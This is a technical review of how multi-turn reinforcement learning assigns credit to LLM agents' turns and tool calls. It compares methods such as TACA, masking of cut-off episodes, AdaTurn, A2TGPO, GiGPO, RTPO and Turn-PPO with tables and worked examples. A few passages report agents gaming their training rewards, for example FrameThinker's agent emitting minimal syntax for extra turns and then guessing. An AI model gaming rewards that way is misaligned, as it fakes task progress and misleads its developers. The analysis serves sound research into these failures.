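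Supervised Replay stores tool calls from episodes with correct answers, with the text that preceded them. At each update, the code draws up to 32 of these examples and trains the model to reproduce the calls. This resembles the alternating training that helped Hao and colleagues' models, so it may protect the format of calls regardless of how the advantages add up.

### Results and ablations

TACA beat multi-turn GRPO on every model and task tested. The mathematics scores are averages over six test sets, in percent.

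| Model and task | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 28.63 | 33.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 39.90 | 43.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 42.59 | 45.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 13.61 | 15.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, coding (unit-test score) | 41.98 | 53.70 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop (success rate) | 56.8 | 67.2 |

Dr. GRPO reached only 29.04% in mathematics at 1.5B, so its changes to the normalisation achieved little of TACA's gain.

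The ablation removed one part at a time from the 1.5B mathematics agent.

| Variant | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| TACA | 33.24% |
| Without Advantage Projection | 30.27% |
| Without Decision Contrast | 30.58% |
| Without Supervised Replay | 30.21% |
| Multi-turn GRPO | 28.63% |

Removing any one of the three parts lowered the score by about three points, so all three seem to help. These losses total 8.7 points, but the full method gained only 4.6 over multi-turn GRPO, which suggests that the parts depend on one another or that the runs vary by chance. The experiments used one training seed and did not measure that variation.

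The ablation does not include Advantage Projection on its own, so it does not establish whether removing negative tool credit is enough to improve training. It shows only that projection helps when the other two parts are also present. The paper also does not report results for TACA in the setting where accuracy fell from 38.95% to 26.64%. Its training curves for TACA cover the first 100 steps with a smaller model and different problems, whereas the decline began after step 200.

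### Agents that stop calling tools

Those curves compare TACA with ReTool, another method for training agents to use code. The ReTool run failed differently from the 3B multi-turn GRPO run. Its model almost entirely stopped calling tools and answered directly, even though the prompt required it to use Python at least once.

| First 100 steps | ReTool | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training problems | 49.17% | 48.09% |
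| Episodes with at least one call | 1.49% | 75.76% |
| Calls attempted | 730 | 54,924 |
| Calls that ran successfully | 79.45% | 86.28% |
| Correct episodes that used a tool | 0.84% | 87.34% |

The difference in execution success is only weak evidence that TACA's agent writes better code. ReTool's rate comes from 75 times fewer calls, made in 27 of the 100 steps, and the two agents may have used tools on different problems.

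The totals also show that judging tools by the success of the episodes that use them can be misleading. Each agent did better with the approach it practised more. In the TACA run, 55% of tool-using episodes were correct, compared with 25% of the others. In the ReTool run, 28% of tool-using episodes were correct, compared with 49% of the others.

Direct answering did not hurt accuracy on the training problems, but TACA scored higher than ReTool on the test sets, 33.24% to 28.59%. The gap was large on AIME 2025, a competition with hard calculations, where TACA scored 8.12% and ReTool scored 1.08%.

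Tool use can also disappear when the loss does not divide by length. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an agent that can zoom in on parts of an image to answer questions about 3D space. They used the token mean and left out episodes that exceeded the turn limit, so that running out of turns would not penalize tool use. The share of episodes with a tool call still fell from about 20% early in training to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. They conclude that GRPO's length bias cannot be the whole explanation.

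The agent may have needed the tool less. A version trained and tested without the zoom tool reached 58.1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that early tool use helped the model learn even though it later stopped using the tool, but the difference is only 1.1 points.

Tools are more useful in some tasks than in others. *VerlTool* (2025), which introduced a training framework for tool-using agents, found that tool calls fell quickly in database tasks, where the model learned to predict the results of most simple queries. In web research, calls rose sharply because the model could not memorise what a search would return.

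Tool use also depends on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool from several starting points, using GRPO with the token mean. Without prior examples of tool use, the model drifted towards very few calls. Prior training on examples that mostly contained one or two calls led to the same decline in one case and to about four calls per episode in another. Prior training on examples with many calls kept tool use high throughout. All these runs used the same averaging rule, so it cannot account for the differences between them.

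### Credit for needless calls

TACA could reward calls that the agent does not need. Within a call, Advantage Projection has little effect on the average update, because the code adds the same amount whichever tool token the model writes next. At the opening marker, however, the code adds this amount only if the agent starts a call instead of answering directly. If calling and answering succeed equally often, so that both have an average advantage of zero, adding 0.196 to the call alone makes the agent prefer calling.

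Decision Contrast can offset this preference only when direct answers earn more reward than tool calls. When both earn the same, $U$ is zero and the extra credit for calling remains. Supervised Replay adds to the risk because it stores every call from a correct episode, including calls that didn't contribute to the answer.

The paper doesn't report how many of TACA's calls were unnecessary. In the training run above, the agent averaged 2.8 calls per episode that used a tool. The prompt required at least one call, so that figure does not show whether the extra credit led to unnecessary ones. A better test would make tools optional, give the agent problems it can already solve without them, and count how often it calls one anyway.

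Other training methods have also led to unnecessary tool calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, after agent training, called tools even for elementary arithmetic. The paper's remedy is to penalise calls only on questions the model could have answered without tools.

Explicit bonuses for tool use carry a similar risk. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image-cropping tool. With Qwen2.5-VL, the bonus increased calls on questions the model could answer without the tool, which gave the tool more chances to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Kim and colleagues found that rewarding tool use greatly increased it but barely improved accuracy.

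Rewarding extra turns can be even worse. *FrameThinker* (2025) tried a reward of 0.2 per turn for an agent that answers questions about long videos. The average number of turns rose above three, but the agent had learned to write just enough valid syntax to get another turn, and then answered at random.

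## Episodes cut off at the turn limit

A turn limit ends some episodes before the agent has answered, bought or submitted anything. The scoring program then has nothing to grade, so it usually gives the episode a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer. If other episodes in the group succeeded, every turn in the cut-off episode gets a negative advantage, including the useful ones. For example, an agent searching a large photograph might zoom in on the right corner just before its turns run out, and that turn would still get a negative advantage.

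### Real deadlines and training limits

A reward of 0 for a cut-off episode is accurate if the agent will face the same turn limit in use. An agent that has no answer after 30 turns has failed a user who allows only 30. Although the useful turns in its episode get the wrong credit, the expected update raises the chance of success within 30 turns.

Other limits exist only to save compute during training. *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li et al., 2026) trained an agent with a limit of six turns and tested it with up to 32. Suppose such an agent can guess after two turns and be right 30% of the time, or search for ten turns and be right 70% of the time. During training the search always earns 0, so the agent learns to guess. The update is unbiased for the goal of success within six turns, but the developer wants success within 32.

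### One group, three treatments

For example, suppose a group has eight episodes with a limit of 30 turns. Three succeed after 10 turns each, one gives a wrong answer after 12, and four reach the limit. The code can score those four as failures with zero reward. Alternatively, it can mask them, leaving their turns out of the loss but still counting their zeros in the group's mean, or remove them from the group before computing the mean.

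| Treatment of the four | Group mean | Advantage, successes | Advantage, wrong answer | Advantage, cut-off episodes | Turns pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 132 |
| Masked, kept in the mean | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | None | 12 |
| Removed from the group | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | None | 12 |

Masking and removal both spare the 120 turns of the cut-off episodes, but they teach different things. Let $M$ be 1 for an episode that finishes and 0 for one that the limit cuts off. If the loss sums over turns and the group is large enough for its mean $b$ to be nearly fixed, the expected update with masking, before division by the standard deviation, is

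$$\mathbb{E}\Big[M(R-b)\sum_h u_h\Big] = \nabla P(\text{success}) - b\,\nabla P(\text{finish}) = \nabla\big[P(\text{success}) + b\,P(\text{cut off})\big]$$

where $b$ stays constant in the differentiation. So masking has the same effect as giving each cut-off episode a reward equal to the baseline. With a mean of 0.375, running out of turns is worth as much as an answer with a 37.5% chance of being right.

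Removing the cut-off episodes raises the baseline to 0.75, the success rate among finished episodes. The update then favors raising that rate, which an agent can do by never finishing the hard episodes.

The next table shows the average advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, for an agent that can either answer now or continue until it reaches the turn limit.

| Treatment | Answer now, 20% chance of being right | Answer now, 50% chance | Run until cut off |
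|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | −0.175 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Masked, kept in the mean | −0.175 | +0.125 | 0 |
| Removed from the group | −0.55 | −0.25 | 0 |

When cut-off episodes count as failures, answering is always at least as good as continuing until the cutoff. If they are masked instead, the agent learns to continue when its chance of answering correctly is below 37.5%, and if they are removed, it does so even at 50%. Continuing may be reasonable if the agent will have more turns in use, since an unfinished search might well have succeeded, but it is harmful if the same limit will apply.

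### Masking in image search and software repair

Mini-o3 is a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. Early in its training, more than 20% of episodes reached the limit on turns or text length. Lai and colleagues argue that nobody knows whether these episodes would have succeeded, so penalising them adds noise and teaches the agent to answer too early. They mask the episodes but still count their zero rewards in the group mean. *Video-o3* (2026) uses the same formula for an agent that searches long videos.

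The ablation used VisualProbe, a set of image-search problems with small targets and many distracting objects. Each problem had 32 attempts.

| Training | Hard | Medium | Easy | Turns per correct episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without masking | 32.2% | 45.7% | 61.1% | 3.0 |
| With masking | 44.4% | 47.9% | 67.4% | 5.5 |

With masking, 14.2% of correct episodes on hard problems took eight or more turns, compared with 1.1% without it. The agent could not have finished episodes that long during training. Masking also improved accuracy most on hard problems, where a long search is most likely to help.

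Masking does not fully make up for a short training limit. Lai and colleagues write that reducing the limit from 16 turns to six cut a ten-day training run to about three days, with a negligible effect on accuracy. But when they compared limits of six and 12 turns on the hard problems, the six-turn agent stopped improving after about 150 steps, while the 12-turn agent learned more slowly but reached a higher peak.

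Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) masks episodes when training an agent to repair software, for a partly different reason. Its reward comes from running tests on the modified code, so an episode can pass without the agent submitting its work. An agent might fix the bug within ten steps and then edit unrelated files until it runs out of turns. If the tests still pass, a shared positive advantage reinforces those edits too. DeepSWE therefore uses compact filtering, which masks every episode that reaches the limit on steps, text or time.

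In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, compact filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Together AI also reports that responses became shorter and episodes took more steps during a run with filtering. The rise in steps can't be attributed to filtering without the same measurements from a run that left it out. A developer could also address only the lucky successes by giving no reward for unsubmitted work.

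### Running until the limit

Masking removes the penalty for never finishing. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, found that the longest episodes in their setting often came from an agent repeating the same commands in a loop. Masking these episodes discards the examples that would teach the agent to avoid loops, and the researchers warn that looping can then become more frequent during training, though they don't report how much more frequent.

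The blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, by kalomaze, makes the same objection more broadly, arguing that training should not ignore an agent's long attempts because nobody masks them once the agent is in use. The post also criticises keeping masked episodes in the group mean, since they then affect the baseline without contributing to the loss. But removing them from the mean would be worse for an agent that tends to stall, because it would raise the value of running out of turns from 0.375 to 0.75 in the example above.

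The post's main example is Open-R1, a project that trained models on single answers. When the project masked over-long answers, rewards rose while test scores fell. Its developers found that larger batches largely fixed the problem, and kalomaze acknowledges that there are too many possible causes to prove masking was responsible.

Mini-o3 itself does badly when its turns are short. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTurn*, report that its accuracy on the hard VisualProbe problems drops from 48.0% with 32 turns to 26.5% with four, because it often keeps zooming until the limit and never answers. Their alternative to penalising or masking such an episode is to make the agent answer:

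1. State the turn limit in the prompt, and vary it between training tasks.
2. If the agent asks for another tool call on its last turn, discard the request.
3. Add an instruction that no tool calls remain and that the agent must give its best answer.
4. Score that answer and train on the episode as usual.

If one of the four cut-off episodes in the example gave a correct answer this way, the group mean would rise to 0.5. Each of that episode's 30 turns would get an advantage of +1, and each turn in the other three would get −1. Training would make 102 turns less likely instead of 132, and it would distinguish a search that had found enough evidence from one that had not.

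| Agent and test limit | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3, 4 turns | 26.5% | 36.7% | 42.4% |
| AdaTurn, 4 turns | 39.0% | 47.6% | 61.2% |
| Mini-o3, 32 turns | 48.0% | 50.4% | 67.0% |
| AdaTurn, 32 turns | 48.1% | 51.0% | 66.7% |

AdaTurn performs much better at four turns and almost as well at 32. The gain could come from forcing answers, stating the turn limit or varying it, and these figures don't separate their effects. They also don't show that masking caused Mini-o3's weakness at four turns, because Mini-o3 never learned to take a stated limit into account.

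### Raising the limit during training

A developer can also start with a low turn limit and raise it during training. Shen, Bai and colleagues (*Thinking vs. Doing*, 2025) raised the limit from 10 turns to 30 for a 12-billion-parameter web agent and compared it with agents trained at a fixed limit. The table gives success rates on two sets of web tasks and the change in episode length on held-out WebVoyager tasks.

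| Limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena | Episode length during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% | |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% | Fell throughout |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% | Rose sharply early on |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% | Fell, then rose as the limit increased |

After training with a fixed limit of 30 turns, the agent did worse on WebVoyager than it had before training. Shen and colleagues describe it as drifting into aimless exploration. In smaller experiments, an agent trained with a limit of 20 at first associated going back and trying random links with success, because those actions appeared in some of its successful episodes. An agent trained with a limit of five improved quickly, then got worse, and often stopped too early even when the test allowed more time.

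Shen and colleagues trained only on successes, so none of this came from penalties on cut-off episodes. Cut-off episodes and wrong answers both contributed nothing, so training did not favor either over the other. The limit affected training by determining which successes the agent could learn from. A low limit allowed only short ones, while a high limit also allowed long ones with many actions that had not helped. Starting with a low limit and raising it later lets the agent learn the basic steps from short successes before it sees the noisier long ones.

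How fast to raise the turn limit is less clear. Raising it quickly to 30 gave 32.25% on WebArena, and adding one turn per round gave 29.50%, but with 62 test tasks the difference is less than two tasks.

Golubev and colleagues doubled the turn limit in a second stage of training on software repair. Episodes became much longer, and success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. On two sets of newer problems, success fell from 36.5% to 35.0% on one and rose from 31.2% to 31.7% on the other. The second stage also used harder problems and doubled the amount of text the model could read, so the higher turn limit may not explain the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

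Raising the limit can also just make the agent take more turns. When *BranPO* (2026) raised it to eight interactions for a search agent, the number of searches grew rapidly unless training masked redundant steps.

### Testing with fewer turns

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested what happens when an agent gets fewer turns than it had in training. They scored cut-off episodes as 0 and told the agent at every turn how many turns remained. They compared training at the full limit with otherwise identical training using BudgetMix, which draws each group's limit from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full limit.

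The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, solved at least once in eight attempts. The tasks are crossing a grid of ice with holes (FrozenLake), revising programs after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), combining tools (BFCL-V3) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL).

| Task and full limit | Test limit | Before training | Trained at full limit | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
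| FrozenLake, 70 | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL-V3, 24 | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Training at the full turn limit improved results on every task when the agent had all its turns, but on none when it had a quarter of them. On DeepCoder-MT, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% with a quarter of the turns before training and 31.5% after. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks become impossible with so few turns, but an agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT task with its first program.

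A likely reason is that the agent had learned to repair its mistakes more than to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues compared the actions of the trained and untrained 4B models in the same situations. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake ones. After a deliberately introduced error, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Repairs use up turns, but a penalty for missing a ten-turn deadline doesn't discourage an agent from making an error at turn two if it fixes the error by turn eight.

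BudgetMix still scores cut-off episodes as failures, yet it did slightly better than ordinary training even at the full limit. Penalising these episodes therefore does not necessarily prevent an agent from using a long limit well, provided that training includes long limits and the agent knows which limit applies. Mini-o3, by contrast, was allowed up to 32 turns in testing but only six in training, so BudgetMix would not have taught it to use the extra turns.

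### Penalties and discounts

A developer who wants short episodes can put that preference into the reward. Golubev and colleagues subtract nothing up to a threshold of $L$ turns, and beyond it they subtract

$$\frac{T-L}{T_{\max}-L}$$

from the reward of an episode with $T$ turns, where $T_{\max}$ is the turn limit. With a threshold of 20 and a limit of 30, a success after 25 turns earns 0.5, and one on the last turn earns 0, the same as a quick failure. An episode that reaches the limit without success earns −1.

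In the group of eight, this affects more than the cut-off episodes. The rewards are now three of 1, one of 0 and four of −1, so the mean is −0.125. The successes get an advantage of +1.21, the wrong answer gets +0.13 and the cut-off episodes get −0.94. Training now slightly encourages the wrong answer because it came before the turn limit. This follows from the developer's preference for quick failures, which use fewer resources than slow ones, but it can teach the agent to give up when it is unlikely to succeed. Golubev and colleagues observe a related problem in their agent, which submits a patch even when the patch is unlikely to work.

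Discounting makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. Zhu and colleagues, in their runs with GiGPO, used a discount of 0.95 per turn for the part of the advantage that compares individual actions. Measured from the first turn, a success on turn 10 is then worth $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$, and one on turn 30 is worth $0.95^{29} \approx 0.23$. Suppose an agent could answer now with a 60% chance of being right, or check its work first and raise that to 80%. At this discount, checking is worthwhile only if it takes five turns or fewer.

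With rewards of 0 and 1, discounting affects only successes, because a failure is worth 0 however long it lasts. An agent with a small chance of success therefore gains nothing by giving up early, whereas under a turn penalty it can. Unlike dividing by the turn count, discounting also doesn't weaken the penalty for long failures.

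## Signals that differ by turn and the length effects they leave

Some methods replace or supplement the shared advantage with a separate score for each turn, so a useful search in a failed episode can avoid a penalty. These scores make credit assignment more precise, but episode length can still affect the update when the code normalises the scores, sums them or averages the loss.

### A charge for every turn

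IGPO, a method for training search agents, rewards each turn by its information gain, which is the change in the model's probability of the correct answer after that turn. The last turn gets the outcome reward instead. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A2TGPO*, describe how IGPO converts these rewards into advantages:

1. Put the rewards from every turn of every episode in the group into one list.
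2. Subtract the list's mean from each reward and divide by the list's standard deviation.
3. For each turn, add up the results from that turn to the end of the episode.

Before the division, and without a discount, turn $t$ of an episode with $T_i$ turns gets

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t}^{T_i} r_{i,k} \;-\; \mu\,(T_i - t + 1)$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the reward at turn $k$ and $\mu$ is the mean of the list. The code subtracts $\mu$ once for every remaining turn. The version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues analyse in *SocialRL* makes the same subtraction but assumes episodes of equal length. When lengths vary, an extra turn raises the total if its reward is above $\mu$ and lowers it otherwise.

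Suppose a group has three successes and three failures. Each success includes a search worth 0.2 and a correct answer worth 1, and two of them include two more searches, also worth 0.2 each. The failures earn nothing at any turn. The group earns 4.4 over 22 turns, so $\mu$ is 0.2. The last column gives the score of each episode's first turn.

| Episode | Turns | Total reward | Total minus 0.2 per turn |
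|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no extra searches | 2 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Success, two extra searches worth 0.3 each | 4 | 1.8 | +1.0 |
| Success, two extra searches worth 0.1 each | 4 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| Short failure | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Medium failure | 4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Long failure | 6 | 0 | −1.2 |

All three successes end in the same correct answer, but the extra searches raise the score of one and lower the score of another. The long failure gets three times the penalty of the short one, whereas dividing by turn count would give it a third of the short one's penalty per turn.

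In a large group, and with a loss that sums over turns, the average update before division by the standard deviation is

$$\nabla\big(\mathbb{E}[R] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}[T]\big) = \mathbb{E}[T]\;\nabla\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

where $R$ is an episode's total reward, $T$ is its number of turns, and $\mu$ stays constant in the first differentiation. The two sides are equal because $\mu$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[R]/\mathbb{E}[T]$. Pooling therefore trains the agent to raise its reward per turn instead of its reward per episode.

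This can teach an agent to guess. Suppose only correct answers earn a reward, and the agent is right 50% of the time if it answers at once and 80% if it searches first. If it does each half the time, $\mu$ is 0.65/1.5, or about 0.43. Searching adds 0.3 to the expected reward, which is less than the 0.43 subtracted for the extra turn, so the agent learns to answer at once. A reward of more than 0.2 for the search itself would make it learn to search instead.

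If the mean $\mu$ is negative, each turn with a reward of zero raises the total instead of lowering it, so a long failure looks better than a short one. Chen and colleagues give badly formatted episodes a reward of −1 in their experiments, so enough of these episodes would make $\mu$ negative.

### Comparing turns at the same position

Chen and colleagues' main objection to pooling is that turns at different positions are not comparable. The first search tends to produce the largest gain because the agent starts with no evidence, so even an ordinary first search scores well in a pooled list. Let $m_t$ be the mean gain at position $t$, $\bar m$ the mean over the whole list and $\sigma$ the list's standard deviation. Their Proposition 1 is that, in large groups, the expected normalised gain at position $t$ is

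$$\frac{m_t - \bar m}{\sigma}$$

An average turn therefore scores above zero at some positions and below zero at others. The offset at a turn's own position doesn't bias a loss that sums over turns, because it is the same whatever the agent does there. The offsets at later positions matter because the agent's choices affect how many later turns there are. If late searches gain less than the overall average, each one lowers the scores of all earlier turns.

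A2TGPO instead compares each gain only with gains at the same turn number in other attempts at the same question. With $\hat g_{i,k}$ as the normalised gain and $\hat R_i$ as the usual shared advantage for the outcome, a turn before the last one gets

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T_i - t}} \sum_{k=t}^{T_i-1} \hat g_{i,k} \;+\; \hat R_i$$

The last turn gets only $\hat R_i$. An average turn now adds zero at every position, which removes the per-turn penalty. Chen and colleagues measured a drift of 1.03 in the mean score across positions with pooling. The drift was 0.00 with same-position groups, as expected, because that method subtracts the mean at each position.

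They also added the parts of A2TGPO to IGPO one at a time, using Qwen3-4B. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on questions that require several searches and on questions that usually require one.

| Method | Several searches | One search |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.02 | 54.97 |
| IGPO, with pooling | 44.88 | 55.12 |
| Same-position groups added | 46.27 | 55.58 |
| Division by $\sqrt{T_i - t}$ added | 46.71 | 55.77 |
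| Clipping range that varies with the gain added | 48.06 | 56.44 |

Same-position groups raised IGPO's accuracy by 1.39 points on questions that require several searches, where pooling had left it behind ordinary GRPO. With these groups, IGPO still beat GRPO by only 0.25 points. Much of the full method's advantage comes from the variable clipping range, which isn't directly related to episode length. The results also don't include the effect of each change on the number of searches.

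Three length effects remain in A2TGPO. First, comparing turns within same-position groups gives an agent no credit for deciding to search again. If every second search raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.2, each one scores zero because it is average for its position. The agent can then learn the value of a second search only from the outcome term.

Second, dividing by the square root keeps the noise at a similar size when scores at different turns are nearly independent, but it leaves consistent scores dependent on length. One turn with a normalised gain of +1 contributes 1, while four such turns contribute 4/√4 = 2. Third, the loss divides each episode's sum by its own number of tokens, so the shared outcome term still favours short successes and long failures.

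### Few episodes left at late turns

Groups of turns at the same position shrink as episodes end. Chen and colleagues sample 16 episodes per question, with up to six tool calls each. If only one episode reaches a given turn, its normalised gain is set to zero. If two reach it with different gains, their normalised gains are always +1 and −1, whether the original gains are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01.

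Chen and colleagues argue that small groups add noise but no bias, and that the outcome term outweighs this noise because the few surviving episodes tend to have very different outcomes from the rest. But when half the episodes in a group succeed, the outcome advantages are +1 and −1, the same size as the scores from two survivors, so such a score can cancel the outcome term.

The episodes still running at later turns aren't a random sample either. Many are still searching because their earlier searches failed, so an average sixth search is average only among episodes that have gone badly so far. Their contexts have also diverged. Chen and colleagues compared the reasoning, queries and search results in different attempts at the same question. The overlap between attempts at the same turn fell from 0.86 at turn 1 to 0.42 at turn 5, which was only slightly above the average overlap of 0.38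 between different turns.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIP-Bench*, train travel-planning agents that revise an itinerary over several exchanges with a simulated user, each counted as one turn. Their method, GTPO, scores how much the plan improved since the previous turn. It normalises these scores across a group of conversations only if at least half the group reached that turn. In a group of eight, a turn reached by three conversations therefore has no normalised score. This avoids unreliable comparisons but loses the signal for the end of the longest conversations.

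GTPO doesn't add up scores from later turns, so the advantage can't depend on how many turns remain. But it also doesn't penalize a choice at turn 2 for a problem that choice causes at turn 6. The loss is still divided by each conversation's number of turns, which gives a good response less weight if a long conversation follows.

With Qwen2.5-14B on the easier tasks, GRPO with only a final reward scored 30% under lenient grading and 4% under strict grading. Same-turn normalisation without GTPO's other two changes raised these scores to 32% and 12%. Shen and colleagues did not test other minimum group sizes or the effect of removing the division by turn count.

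### Comparing actions in the same state

GiGPO compares actions that agents took in the same state, even if they reached it at different turns. Feng and colleagues observe that attempts at the same task often return to the same webpage or room, so the code can find these comparisons in existing episodes without sampling new ones. It collects the actions taken in each repeated state, computes the discounted reward that followed each action, and normalises these values within the state. *State2State*'s authors write the combined advantage, in *State2State* (2026), as

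$$A(a_t) = A^{\text{episode}} + \omega\, A^{\text{state}}(a_t)$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison within the state.

In one of Feng and colleagues' WebShop examples, an agent opens the wrong product from a results page, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another episode, the agent clicks to the next page of results and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per turn and a purchase immediately after the right product opens, the returns are 0.95 for opening the right product, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for going to the next page. Subtracting their mean gives +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. Opening the wrong product still gets credit because the agent recovered, and it gets less than opening the right one only because of the discount.

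The comparison within a state can therefore favour short routes to success, but it doesn't correct the episode term. *TAPO* (2026) describes stepwise training as usual for such methods. In this training, every turn still carries its episode's advantage, so the averaging rule determines how much a long failure counts. Adding Outcome-Mass Alignment to GiGPO changed this weighting and slightly improved its results on ALFWorld.

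Episode length can also affect the new term. If a failing agent returns to the same results page nine times, it adds nine zeros to that page's list of returns, while a successful agent that visits once adds one positive return. The mean for that state is therefore turn-weighted too. If no other visit matches a state, its only action scores zero in the new term, leaving only the shared episode term.

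Repeated states are common in ALFWorld and WebShop, where Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12% and 9%, respectively. Such states are harder to identify in open-ended search. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on questions that require several searches, GiGPO beat GRPO by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, depending on the model.

### Restarting from the same state

In *RTPO*, Li and colleagues argue that episodes in different states at turn $k$ do not provide a valid local comparison. One agent may be writing a search query while another is running code. Comparing their outcomes adds this term to the advantage:

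$$\frac{G-1}{G}\big(v(s_k) - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)$$

The term depends only on the episode's position before turn $k$, so it adds noise but no bias to a loss that sums over turns. It can bias a loss that divides by the number of turns.

RTPO removes the term by creating new attempts from the same state:

1. Play one complete episode and save the state of the environment at every turn.
2. Go back to the last turn and sample $G-1$ new attempts from that state to the end.
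3. Subtract the mean outcome of these attempts from each outcome, and train only on the responses at that turn.
4. Move back one turn and repeat with the updated model, until the first turn.

Each attempt's outcome counts once, and each turn's loss is divided by the number of tokens in that turn's response, so the number of later turns affects neither the turn's advantage nor its weight. This removes both turn-weighted statistics and turn-count division, leaving only the token-level bias within a response.

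The new attempts require much more sampling. With $G = 8$ and a ten-turn episode, RTPO samples seven attempts from each of the ten turns. If each attempt ends at turn 10, this takes 385 new turns, compared with 80 for an ordinary group of eight. The code must also be able to save and restore the environment's state, which may not be possible on a live website.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python tool and web search. The table gives average accuracy over eight test sets and the number of tool calls on the mathematics and question-answering sets. SeeUPO is another method that updates the model one turn at a time.

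| Method | Accuracy | Calls, mathematics | Calls, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.97% | 1,631 | 428 |
| GRPO | 53.71% | 220 | 440 |
| SeeUPO | 57.68% | 349 | 507 |
| RTPO | 61.66% | 771 | 1,480 |

RTPO beat GRPO by 7.95 points, or about 15% of GRPO's score. The paper's figure of 21.5% is the difference between the two methods' relative gains over the untrained model.

In mathematics, GRPO cut the number of calls by 87%, while RTPO cut it by just over half. On the question-answering sets, RTPO more than tripled calls, sometimes with little benefit. It made 867 calls on 2WikiMultihopQA to GRPO's 226 and scored only 2.5 points higher. Without a penalty for turns, a method does not discourage searches that leave the outcome unchanged.

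To separate credit assignment from RTPO's handling of shortened histories, Li and colleagues also gave every method the full history on four mathematics test sets. RTPO's credit assignment scored 79.13%, compared with 78.15% for ARPO, which branches episodes after tool calls, and 76.33% for SeeUPO. On AIME 2024, RTPO's scored 66.67%, while the other two methods both scored 73.33%. The comparison omits ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't measure the gain from replacing a shared advantage.

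### Predicting the outcome from each turn

A learned value function avoids comparison groups altogether. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, train one to predict the final reward from the history before each response. In the simplest version, without a discount, a turn's advantage is the change in this prediction:

$$A_n = V_{n+1} - V_n, \qquad A_N = r - V_N$$

where $N$ is the last turn and $r$ is the final reward. If an ALFWorld agent has a success chance of 0.8 before and after opening a drawer, that turn scores zero. Adding up the advantages from turn $n$ to the end gives $r - V_n$, because all the predictions in between cancel. Extra turns therefore don't change the total, as they do when the code pools turn rewards.

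Turn-PPO was more stable than GRPO on WebShop and Sokoban, where GRPO training often collapsed. In *SocialRL*, Wang and colleagues used PPO with a value for each turn, and dialogue goal achievement was 9.9 points higher than with multi-turn GRPO and the same rewards. Their analysis of GRPO pools the turn rewards, but their dialogues can end early once the agent reaches its goal. A penalty for each turn could therefore have contributed to GRPO's lower score.

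How the loss is averaged still matters, even with perfect predictions. Turn-PPO's published objective divides each episode's loss by its number of tokens. Suppose turns are equally long, an agent picks one of three actions with equal probability, and its chance of success before acting is 0.6.

| Action | Success chance | Advantage | Episode length | Advantage / length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.2 | 20 turns | +0.010 |
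| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | 5 turns | +0.020 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.3 | 10 turns | −0.030 |

The division makes the update favour B over A, although A is more likely to succeed. With a constant divisor, the update would favour A.

PPO usually uses a setting called $\lambda$ to blend the change in prediction with the rewards that followed. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the one-step change above. At $\lambda = 1$, it is $r - V_n$ at every turn, and dividing by length causes the same bias as in GRPO.

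Length can distort the predictions too, because Li and colleagues also divide the value function's training loss by each episode's number of turns. Suppose half the episodes that pass through a state succeed after five turns in total and half fail after 20. The successes have weights of 1/5 and the failures 1/20, so the best-fitting prediction is

$$V = \frac{1/5}{1/5 + 1/20} = 0.8$$

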